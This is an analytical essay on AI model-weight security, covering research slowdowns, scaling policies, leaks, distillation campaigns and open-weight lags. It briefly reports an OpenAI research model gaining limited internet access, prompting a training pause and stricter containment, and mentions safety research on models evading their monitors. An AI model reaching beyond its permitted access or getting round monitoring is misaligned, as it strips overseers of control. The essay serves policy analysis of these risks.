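The forecast that state-proof security would slow research a lot is based on many small frustrations. Researchers would have to wait for approvals, and a false alarm could lock them out of their workspace until someone cleared the alarm. They would also hear less about other teams' results and have fewer colleagues to consult, and they might enjoy the job less.

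Approval delays slow short experiments the most. If each approval takes a day, a researcher who runs two-day experiments and needs each result to plan the next spends three days on each and completes a third fewer. A 30-day training run takes only about 3 percent longer. Researchers can reduce the delay by preparing several experiments at once, but not if each depends on the one before.

Some of these restrictions have little to do with weights.

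| Restriction | What it mainly protects | Research it probably hurts most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for experiments and tools | Weights and the systems around them | Short experiments that build on one another |
| Limits on data leaving the network | Weights | Studies of a model's internal workings |
| Limited access to the newest models | Weights | Tests of those models, and work they could help with |
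| Separated teams | Ideas | Work that combines several teams' findings |

A company could protect its weights without separating its teams, so a forecast that counts all four restrictions overstates how much weight security alone slows research. A company may also limit the use of its newest model because it doesn't yet trust the model, which would slow research even if nobody were trying to steal the weights.

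Limiting access to new models slows research more as those models do more of the work. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successor. Such a wait would have little point if new models contributed nothing.

Securing model weights might slow safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers can often test an idea on a small model, which needs little protection, and move to the largest one only if the idea works. Much safety research examines how the most capable model responds to new training, or whether it can get past the systems that monitor it, and researchers can't learn this from a small model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings also produce large amounts of data, which security staff might not let out of the network.

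If safety research does slow more than capability research, a new model could be less safe despite arriving later. Suppose strict security slows capability research by 10 percent and safety research by 20 percent. A model that would have been ready in 12 months now takes 12/0.9, or about 13.3, months. In that time, safety researchers complete 13.3 × 0.8, or about 10.7, months' worth of their usual work, compared with the 12 months' worth they would have completed without the security.

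These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be small. Some capability research also needs the strongest model, especially reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Some safety tests need only the model's answers, which researchers can get without access to the weights. Nobody seems to have compared capability and safety research inside a company with strict security.

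### Looking for a measured slowdown

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind weighs higher security levels against "substantial innovation costs". This suggests that a leading AI laboratory expects strong security to slow its work enough to affect how much security it adopts. But the phrase comes with no figure, and a company that wanted to spend less on security would have reason to emphasise the slowdown.

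Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks both companies need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers better and restrict what staff can see. Such measures could slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the same findings, also warns that stronger security could be very costly for the companies.

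Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that protecting AI from state attackers is either impossible or not worth the delay. He accepts much of this view, including that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, a company can't require a security clearance from everyone, because many essential staff aren't American citizens.

He would protect fewer things very well, putting most of the effort into weights and giving up on protecting many algorithmic secrets. A company could apply the strictest rules only to its most sensitive models. Governments and charities could pay for shared tools, including well-documented interfaces that let staff query and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Security can also save people time. Single sign-on, which lets someone use one login for many services, is safer and more convenient than a separate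 password for each.

Brundage also points to the private keys that secure internet shopping and email. Their owners guard them closely, yet billions of people rely on them every day. The comparison fits serving a model to customers better than it fits research, because a private key does one narrow job and rarely changes, while researchers constantly alter a model and look for new uses for it.

Brundage shows how a company might reduce the slowdown but doesn't measure it. He says nobody will know how small the burden of weight security can become until people try. The nearest thing to a measurement is Asad and Grunseid's finding that training ran 10 to 13 percent slower on eight protected chips. But that is lost machine time, and the forecasts mostly concern researchers' time.

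A company that introduced access limits one team at a time could compare how many experiments each team completed before and after the limits. It would have to allow for other changes, since better AI assistants might double a team's output in the same months that new rules cut it by a tenth. The company probably has these records already, but it has little reason to publish them.

Even a good measurement would tend to understate how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research. Companies add protections gradually and, according to Brundage, do as much as they think they can manage. They will usually start with the protections that disrupt research least. A small slowdown at SL3 is therefore weak evidence that the next step would also slow research only a little.

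Some security work hardly disturbs research. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Adding a former intelligence officer to the security team costs money but doesn't take anyone away from training models. Research starts to slow if, on that officer's advice, the company lets fewer people use its newest model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

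Security can have the opposite effect and permit a developer to scale, but only if the developer is willing to wait until its security is ready. Anthropic made the clearest promise to wait. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and it committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. These levels are Anthropic's own, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

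Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation organisation METR on the general idea behind such policies, has said he never expected them to cause a substantial voluntary pause. He hoped the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard would make a company work harder on its safeguards. METR's original proposal also suggested exceptions for a company whose competitors were racing ahead. Some critics remember Anthropic's promise differently. One says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

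The policy's first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer adequately show that the risk was low. That month, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who could get access to the systems that handle the weights.

Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic about what the standard was for. Some people thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding goal in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the limits on outgoing data that it had spent so much effort on.

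If Anthropic would have waited to meet the broader standard, narrowing it let the company proceed sooner without making the weights any safer. Changing a requirement is usually quicker than meeting it, so a grant that helped a company meet its original standard four months early would save it much less than four months.

Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster, which he welcomes, and to concentrate on protecting weights, which he is less sure about. He considers the limits on outgoing data a reasonable but debatable bet. If he is right, the promise led Anthropic to improve security sooner because it wanted to keep scaling. Someone who saw only the dates might instead conclude that better security led to the larger models.

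The next levels were harder to meet. Most people understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky felt that the company could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

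He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account shows that a company can also avoid a pause by judging the model less dangerous. Better security would relieve some of that pressure, which might make the company's risk assessments more honest without changing when it trains the next model.

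Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic instead promised to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Karnofsky argued that some competitors close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company stop or slow down significantly on its own.

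Critics object that a promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky thinks the old promise was badly designed, and some critics think Anthropic broke it. If either is right, inadequate security was unlikely to stop Anthropic for long, so better security would probably not speed it up much.

The size of the permission effect can be written as

expected time gained = chance the company would really wait × time by which security shortens the wait.

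Suppose security is ready four months early. If the company would certainly have waited for it, its next model arrives four months sooner. If there was only a 10 percent chance that the company would have waited, the expected gain is 0.4 months, or about 12 days, and a one-month delay from slower research would outweigh that gain.

Other developers had promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and the policies often left unclear who could make or veto them. Some companies had weakened their commitments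 without clearly explaining why.

The scores cover all kinds of risk management, not just security, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Still, vague promises make a large permission effect less likely, because a company that has never said when it would stop scaling can easily continue.

Legal penalties may do little to change this. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is little more than 1 percent of the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4. A company can also rewrite its framework before doing something that would violate it.

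### Where security stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the ratings, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen told the newspaper that neither company fully met SL3, a level she considered far too low to stop a state like China.

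Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews, saying that RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. This objection is reasonable, since outsiders might miss protections that a company keeps secret. But they might also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Faisal reports that the company treated sophisticated insiders as outside the scope of its current safeguards, along with state attackers using new chains of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, though it was investing heavily to do so.

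SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. If Anthropic's safeguards don't cover its most sophisticated insiders, they may well fall slightly short of SL3, as the reviews found. People with and without full access to the company's systems therefore reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published before the newspaper's report, also put frontier companies' security at roughly SL3.

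In 2024, Ladish thought most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. If both estimates are about right, the two leading companies have gained at most one level since then, and perhaps much less. The comparison is rough because different people made the estimates and Ladish was describing AI companies in general. But security clearly hasn't kept up with the models.

### What continued scaling shows

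Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. More than a year later, it still considered its security inadequate for models at that level, yet it had continued to build and release better ones, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic evidently did not pause for lack of protection against states, so having SL4 in 2025 would not have ended a pause.

This is good evidence against a large permission effect from SL4 so far, but weaker evidence about the lower levels. Anthropic might have delayed Opus 4 if it had been unable to protect the weights from ordinary criminals, and some of its security work before the release may have helped it launch on time. Funding basic protections at a developer that has none could therefore speed up that developer more than funding SL4 at a developer that would continue without it.

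Continued scaling also doesn't prove that the risk of theft had no effect. Anthropic might have trained larger models, or spent more on them, if it had trusted its defences. An investor might have put in slightly less money because a spy could copy the result. These effects would make the models smaller or later without a visible pause. Better protection could also lead to risk compensation, where a company takes more risks because it feels safer.

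Security work that has little permission effect under voluntary policies could have a large one if governments made security a legal requirement. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do far more on security and should have to. If a law prohibited training beyond some level of capability without SL4, a developer that reached SL4 six months sooner could start that training six months sooner. Even then, AI progress might be slower with both the law and the security work than with neither.

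### OpenAI's pause

The strongest case for a permission effect comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then restarted under stricter containment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

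The episode fits well with the idea that stronger safeguards permit work to continue, because OpenAI stopped when a safeguard failed and resumed once its safeguards were stronger. If it had built the stricter containment earlier, it might not have lost those 11 days. But the containment could also slow research, because models can no longer look things up on the live internet during training. Whether OpenAI gained or lost time overall depends on how often it would otherwise have had to pause and how much the new limits hinder its work.

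But OpenAI had to contain a model, which is a different problem from keeping thieves out. A model in training already has permission to run inside the company's network, so containment has to limit what it can reach and do. A thief is usually an outsider or an employee trying to copy the weights. Stopping the thief may require staff checks, locked buildings and trustworthy suppliers, none of which would have kept OpenAI's model off the internet.

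The two kinds of protection overlap. Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls against both theft and a model copying itself out. An isolated network helps with both, and so does a limit on outgoing data. With a limit of one megabyte a second, 35 megabytes could leave in 35 seconds, less than 0.002 percent of a two-terabyte file. However, OpenAI's central system stops the model's output, which wouldn't prevent a thief from copying the weights straight from storage.

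About two months after OpenAI restarted training, the newspaper's sources put the company at or just below SL3, so it had resumed training its strongest models without weight security that could withstand a state attacker. This suggests that containment, rather than protection from theft, mattered to the decision. The pause is therefore much stronger evidence that better containment can let a company proceed than that better protection from theft can.

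### Anthropic's delay

A delay at Anthropic comes closer to testing the effect of weight security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei specifically included weight security among the reasons for the delay, which ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes to safety. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic would use the extra weeks to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment.

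Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was unhappy with its progress on safety and security by January. Taken at face value, the delay shows the permission effect at the stage when security isn't yet good enough to permit training. Anthropic has a model it wants to train, and it is waiting partly because its weights aren't secure enough.

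How much time better security would have saved depends on the other reason for waiting. If teams work on security and alignment side by side, then

length of delay = the longer of the time needed for security and the time needed for alignment.

Finishing the security work in advance would have let pretraining start sooner only if that work took longer than the alignment work. If security needed six weeks and alignment needed four, for example, pretraining could have started two weeks sooner. Anthropic hasn't published the two schedules.

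The company may also have wanted to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. If the company delayed partly for this reason, better security might not have shortened the delay at all. Better security would not shorten Amodei's proposed 14-day wait either, because its length is fixed.

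The delay also had a more immediate downside. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to other projects, including alignment. This presumably slowed some capability research, but we can't tell how much of the slowdown to attribute to weight security without knowing how many of those employees went to work on it.

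The announcement also complicates Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow significantly by itself, though six weeks may not count as significant. Anthropic chose the delay after dropping the old promise, so Amodei might have announced the same delay even if the company had never written a policy.

### Why these histories can't settle cause

Two companies and a few delays are too little evidence for an estimate, and the companies decide most of what outsiders learn. A company has more reason to announce a pause that makes it look careful than to announce that a security rule spoiled an experiment or that it ignored a warning.

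The dates don't show whether security sped up or slowed down a company's work either. A company usually improves its security just as it prepares to train or release a stronger model, because a stronger model is more worth stealing. Security and capabilities would therefore rise together even if security had no effect on scaling. A dangerous new capability could also prompt a company to tighten security and postpone training at the same time, which would make security look like the cause of the delay.

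The clearest evidence would be a record of what a company was waiting for before it started a training run. If the run had enough chips, staff and money, had passed every other safety check, and began the day after the company passed a security test, security probably determined the start date. If the company failed the test and started anyway, something else probably determined the date. Researchers would need many of these records from several companies, including companies that never announced a pause.

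Anthropic's decision in January could provide one of them. If the company extends the delay because its alignment work is finished but its weights still aren't secure enough, weight security will for once be the reason a frontier model was delayed. If it starts training with security still around SL3, outsiders will need to know what changed in those six weeks to tell whether security made any difference.

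## Incident and market records: how far weight security slows diffusion

A follower can get a leading model's abilities by stealing its weights, distilling it, waiting for someone to publish an equally good open-weight model, or training its own. Weight security blocks only theft, so the delay it causes depends on how likely theft is and how quickly the other three routes work. Incident reports offer some evidence about theft, and market records offer better evidence about the other routes.

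### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. That fits the record of the leading developers, but outsiders had obtained weights from other companies by then, and other kinds of AI secrets have leaked several times.

| When | Owner | What outsiders obtained | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2023 | Google | Files about AI chips and supercomputers | An employee copied them |
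| October 2022 | NovelAI | Image-generating models and source code | Break-in |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details from staff discussions of its technology | Break-in to a messaging system |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of the first Llama models | Someone posted them online |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Compressed copy of an older model | A customer's employee posted it |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Over 500,000 lines of source code | Anthropic exposed it by mistake |
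| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview | Unauthorised users reached the model |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Customers' data and unfinished models | Criminals used internal credentials |

None of these incidents gave outsiders the weights of a leading closed model. Meta had sent Llama to approved researchers, and the weights were on a public forum within about a week. Meta published the next version of Llama openly that July. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google case, of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

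Anthropic's source code was exposed for about three hours, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Some of OpenAI's unreleased models appeared briefly in a menu for paying customers, who tried them but couldn't copy them. People also used a model without having its weights in the Mythos incident, which AI Engineering Signal's *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch.

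The closest thing to a weight theft since December 2025 was a breach in early October at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for more than 10,000 other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. A Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes the models as unfinished weights. Fireworks hasn't said whether the intruders copied whole files.

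Fireworks isn't a frontier developer. One of its customers, the software company Notion, used it to run open-weight models, and the unfinished models may well have been adaptations of models that anyone could download. If so, the breach hurt the customers but spread little new capability.

### Why a clean record proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. An owner who does notice may not disclose it. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 break-in within months, but the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

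Even an honest victim can take weeks to find out what it lost. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks reported no sign that the intruders had reached account or model data, according to 杨. A month later, with help from an outside security firm, the company added the unfinished models to its account of the breach.

Bayes' rule shows how little silence can mean. Let h be the chance, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a frontier model, and let v be the chance that the public would have heard about it. If the public has heard nothing, the chance of a hidden theft is

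h(1 − v)/(1 − hv).

Suppose h, the prior chance of a theft, is 50 percent. If v, the chance that a theft would become public, is 20 percent, the lack of any publicly known theft lowers the chance that one happened only to 44 percent. If v is 80 percent, the chance falls to 17 percent. These inputs are invented, but v surely differs between attackers. A criminal usually has to sell the stolen model or threaten to publish it, and either may attract attention. A spy agency can use its copy in secret for years. The lack of known thefts is therefore fair evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, but poor evidence that states haven't.

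The *International AI Safety Report* also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Such breaches show that capable attackers can get into companies at the centre of the AI industry, which raises estimates of states' ability to steal model weights. But email servers don't hold weights, so these breaches don't show that any state has stolen them.

### Criminals steal access instead

杨 reports that the Fireworks intruders aimed to steal the tokens that give customers access to AI models, which criminals resell through illicit services. The intruders don't seem to have been after weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a wave of these attacks, known as "LLMjacking". Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some victims lost $1 million before cutting off the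 criminals.

With hijacked access, unlike a stolen copy of the weights, the victim pays for the chips and the criminals get upgrades automatically. But the developer can watch what they do and shut them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, before Anthropic disrupted the operation.

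Securing the weights would not have stopped that group, but better protection of customers' keys might have. Criminals have much more reason to steal the weights when a model's safeguards reliably block the task, because they can retrain a stolen copy to comply. Weight theft may therefore become more attractive as safeguards on the service improve.

### Distillation by rival companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, through millions of requests and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation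 the core of the companies' development strategy.

Distillation requires only the target model's answers to a very large number of questions, so it can be done without a break-in. The most valuable answers include the reasoning that led to them. Since American developers don't serve China, Chinese companies go through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from.

Anthropic has published its own counts, which cover only requests to its Claude models.

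| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

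Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect users' questions and the answers they received. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports on a flaw in an OpenAI system that might have made distillation even cheaper.

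Counting exchanges is easier than working out how much time they saved. The agencies say distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but do not say by how many months. Anthropic found large gains in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figure either. Anthropic competes with the companies and wants the government to act against them, so it has an interest in making distillation look important, though it is also well placed to count requests to its own service.

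The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates, but even then their list can't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain hazardous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, and that it doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. A company that secures its weights perfectly but sells access to the model can still lose much of what it wanted to protect through distillation.

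Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one roughly shows how long a follower must wait without stealing anything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days an open-weight model took to match a score a closed model had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

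The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The average gap in the newer estimate was about the size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. By Mozilla's figures, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open ones can.

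The lag looks longer for some of the abilities that matter most for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports on Epoch AI's index of hacking and related skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

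Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look better than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months.

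| Estimate | Basis | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Days to match an earlier closed model's score | 3 (best American model: 6) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
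| *how far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| Casper and colleagues, March 2026 | Earlier published estimates | 6–12 |

These estimates measure the lag from the closed model's public release, but a thief may steal the model months earlier. If a company tests a model privately for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, stealing it when testing began could have given the thief a seven-month head start. The estimates also count until the open weights are published, but a company like Moonshot has its own model before then, so it waits less than the public does.

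The lag also already reflects any time the Chinese companies save through distillation. If they depend on it as heavily as the agencies say, blocking it would lengthen the lag, and stealing weights would then save them more time.

### What a stolen copy doesn't include

A thief needs chips to run the model. Two standard servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, would hold a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, they would cost $1,920 a day. A criminal gang could afford that, and compressing the weights would lower the cost.

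Using the stolen model to speed up AI research takes many more chips, because a rival would want thousands of copies running experiments, and the experiments need chips too. An established developer can run the model on chips that now serve its own model, but this leaves less capacity for customers. A government without large data centres would get a useful assistant for its hackers or weapons scientists, but not a leading AI programme.

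The thief also does not get what the owner learned by training the model. A company that reaches the same level on its own has tested its data, fixed its training software and taught its staff how to do it again. The stolen model can help with some of this, for example by writing code or generating training data, but the thief may still struggle to build the next model and may need to steal again a year later.

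### Estimating the delay

Suppose others would match a model L months after its owner finishes it, even without stealing it. With probability p, a follower steals it after T months, where T is less than L. If there is no theft, the follower has to wait the full L months. Perfect security would then delay the follower's access, on average, by

p(L − T).

With L = 6, T = 1 and p = 0.5, the average delay is 2.5 months. Security adds five months in the half of cases where someone would otherwise have stolen the model, and nothing in the rest.

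Real security is imperfect. If it reduces the probability of theft from 50 to 20 percent, the average delay is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 months. If it only lengthens the theft from one month to three, the average delay is 0.5 × 2, or one month. If the thief would need longer than L to get the file out, security adds no delay, since the thief would do better to wait.

The evidence is best for L, but estimates still range from 3 to 12 months. T and p are guesses that also vary by attacker, so one number can't describe all followers.

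| Case | L | T | p | Average delay from perfect security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released model, shortest recent lag | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 month |
| Released model, middling lag | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 months |
| Released model, longest lag on private tests | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 months |
| Model never released | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 months |
| Small group, open-weight models keep up | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 months |
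| Small group, nobody publishes an equal | 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.9 months |

A model that its owner never releases has a longer L because rivals can't distil it. They also may not know what it can do, so they have less idea which research to copy. The 12 months in the table is an assumption, and it would be too long if several companies were about to make the same advance independently. A company can also keep an unreleased model on fewer machines, which should make p smaller. Still, theft is the only quick way to get such a model, so each percentage point that weight security takes off p slows diffusion the most for these models.

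This matters most for a model that can automate AI research, because its owner may prefer to use it internally for months before selling it. The measured lags are weak evidence about that situation because they come from a market in which companies release their best models fairly soon and rivals immediately start to learn from them.

A small group such as a terrorist organisation could not train a frontier model in five years. But as long as other people publish weights, it can download a model with the hacking skills that closed models had six or seven months earlier. Developers can't take back published weights, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of modified text models without safeguards are already available.

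The last row of the table applies if developers stop publishing weights at some level of danger, so the dispute over open release affects how much theft matters. If they do stop, L jumps from months to years. A one-in-ten chance of theft then means a group gets the model 5.9 months early on average, compared with 2.5 months for a one-in-two chance of theft when everybody will soon have the model. The 5.9-month average is a poor summary because it represents a 10 percent chance that a dangerous group gets the model nearly five years early.

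### Weight security and distillation defences together

The value of protecting weights also depends on what else a developer protects. Suppose blocking distillation raises L from 6 to 9 months, while T and p stay at 1 and 0.5.

| Protection | Average wait for the follower |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 3.5 months |
| Distillation blocked | 5 months |
| Weights secured | 6 months |
| Both | 9 months |

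Securing the weights alone delays diffusion by 2.5 months and blocking distillation alone delays it by 1.5, but doing both delays it by 5.5. Closing one route gains a developer less while the other stays open.

Blocking distillation could backfire if it drove a rival to put more effort into theft. If p rose to 0.8, the average wait with distillation blocked and the weights unsecured would fall to 2.6 months, which is shorter than with no protection. Nobody has shown that Chinese companies would react this strongly, and stealing a model is a more serious step than breaking a supplier's terms of use. But the agencies' recommendations deal with suspicious accounts, altered answers and shared intelligence about distillation, so a developer that followed only those would leave its weights open to theft.

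### What slower diffusion does to AI progress

If a rival gets the model five months later, its next model may also come up to five months later. The delay would be the full five months only if the stolen copy would have helped the rival build its next model as much as a model it had trained itself, which is doubtful because a thief misses much of what it would have learned from training. The effect on the frontier is smaller still, because slowing a follower doesn't directly slow the leader, and the stolen copy would have advanced the frontier only if the follower had enough chips to overtake the leader.

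A public leak can speed up progress in a way that a secret theft doesn't. Within about two weeks of the Llama leak, programmers had a version running on ordinary laptops, and their software proved useful for many later models. Meta was already sharing the weights with researchers, so some of this would have happened without the leak. But the episode suggests that preventing a public leak can slow work on ways to run models on cheaper hardware, which is a small negative capability externality.

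The benefits of diffusion mostly come from lawful use. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A startup or university can't openly work with stolen weights. Theft therefore spreads a model mainly to people who ignore the law or whose government protects them, so preventing theft reduces competition and safety research less than preventing open release would. The main exception is when a company steals a model, uses it to train its own, and releases that new model openly.

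For the same reason, weight security probably does little to protect the leader's sales. Customers in the leader's home market won't knowingly buy a stolen model from a gang, and they can already choose an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Distillation is a greater commercial threat because distilled models go on sale. Weight security mainly preserves a military and strategic advantage, since a rival can use a stolen model for those purposes without anyone's permission.

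If the same actors eventually get the same model, a delay of a few months has lasting value only if people use the time to prepare. Defenders could find and fix software flaws in that time, but it would rarely be enough to develop a new vaccine.

### Stopping criminals and stopping states

Keeping weights from criminals and terrorists limits misuse with almost no effect on the pace of AI, since they want to use a model rather than build a better one. The two leading companies are reportedly at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, and no criminal group is known to have taken a frontier model, so p may already be low. If so, more security would delay their access only slightly on average, although a rare theft could be very harmful.

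For now, hijacking a paying customer's account or downloading an open-weight model is easier for criminals than stealing weights. Protecting access keys might therefore do more to reduce criminal misuse this year than adding more security around the weights. That would change if closed models developed dangerous abilities that no open-weight developer was willing to publish.

States have more to gain from theft and a better chance of success. Stopping them requires SL4 or SL5, which no frontier developer has. Stopping them would also affect the pace of AI more, because China's leading companies have the engineers and at least some of the chips to build on a stolen model. But those companies can also distil released models, and they are perhaps three to ten months behind without any known theft, so securing an ordinary commercial model would probably delay them only briefly. The delay is longer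 for a secret model that speeds up research. Being shut out of such a model would also hurt a follower most, giving it the strongest reason to race or resort to sabotage.

The two problems are partly linked, because a state might fail to guard its stolen copy. If there is a 30 percent chance that a state steals a model, and a 20 percent chance that criminals then steal that copy or a careless employee leaks it, the model has a 6 percent chance of escaping through the state, even if the developer's own defences against criminals never fail.

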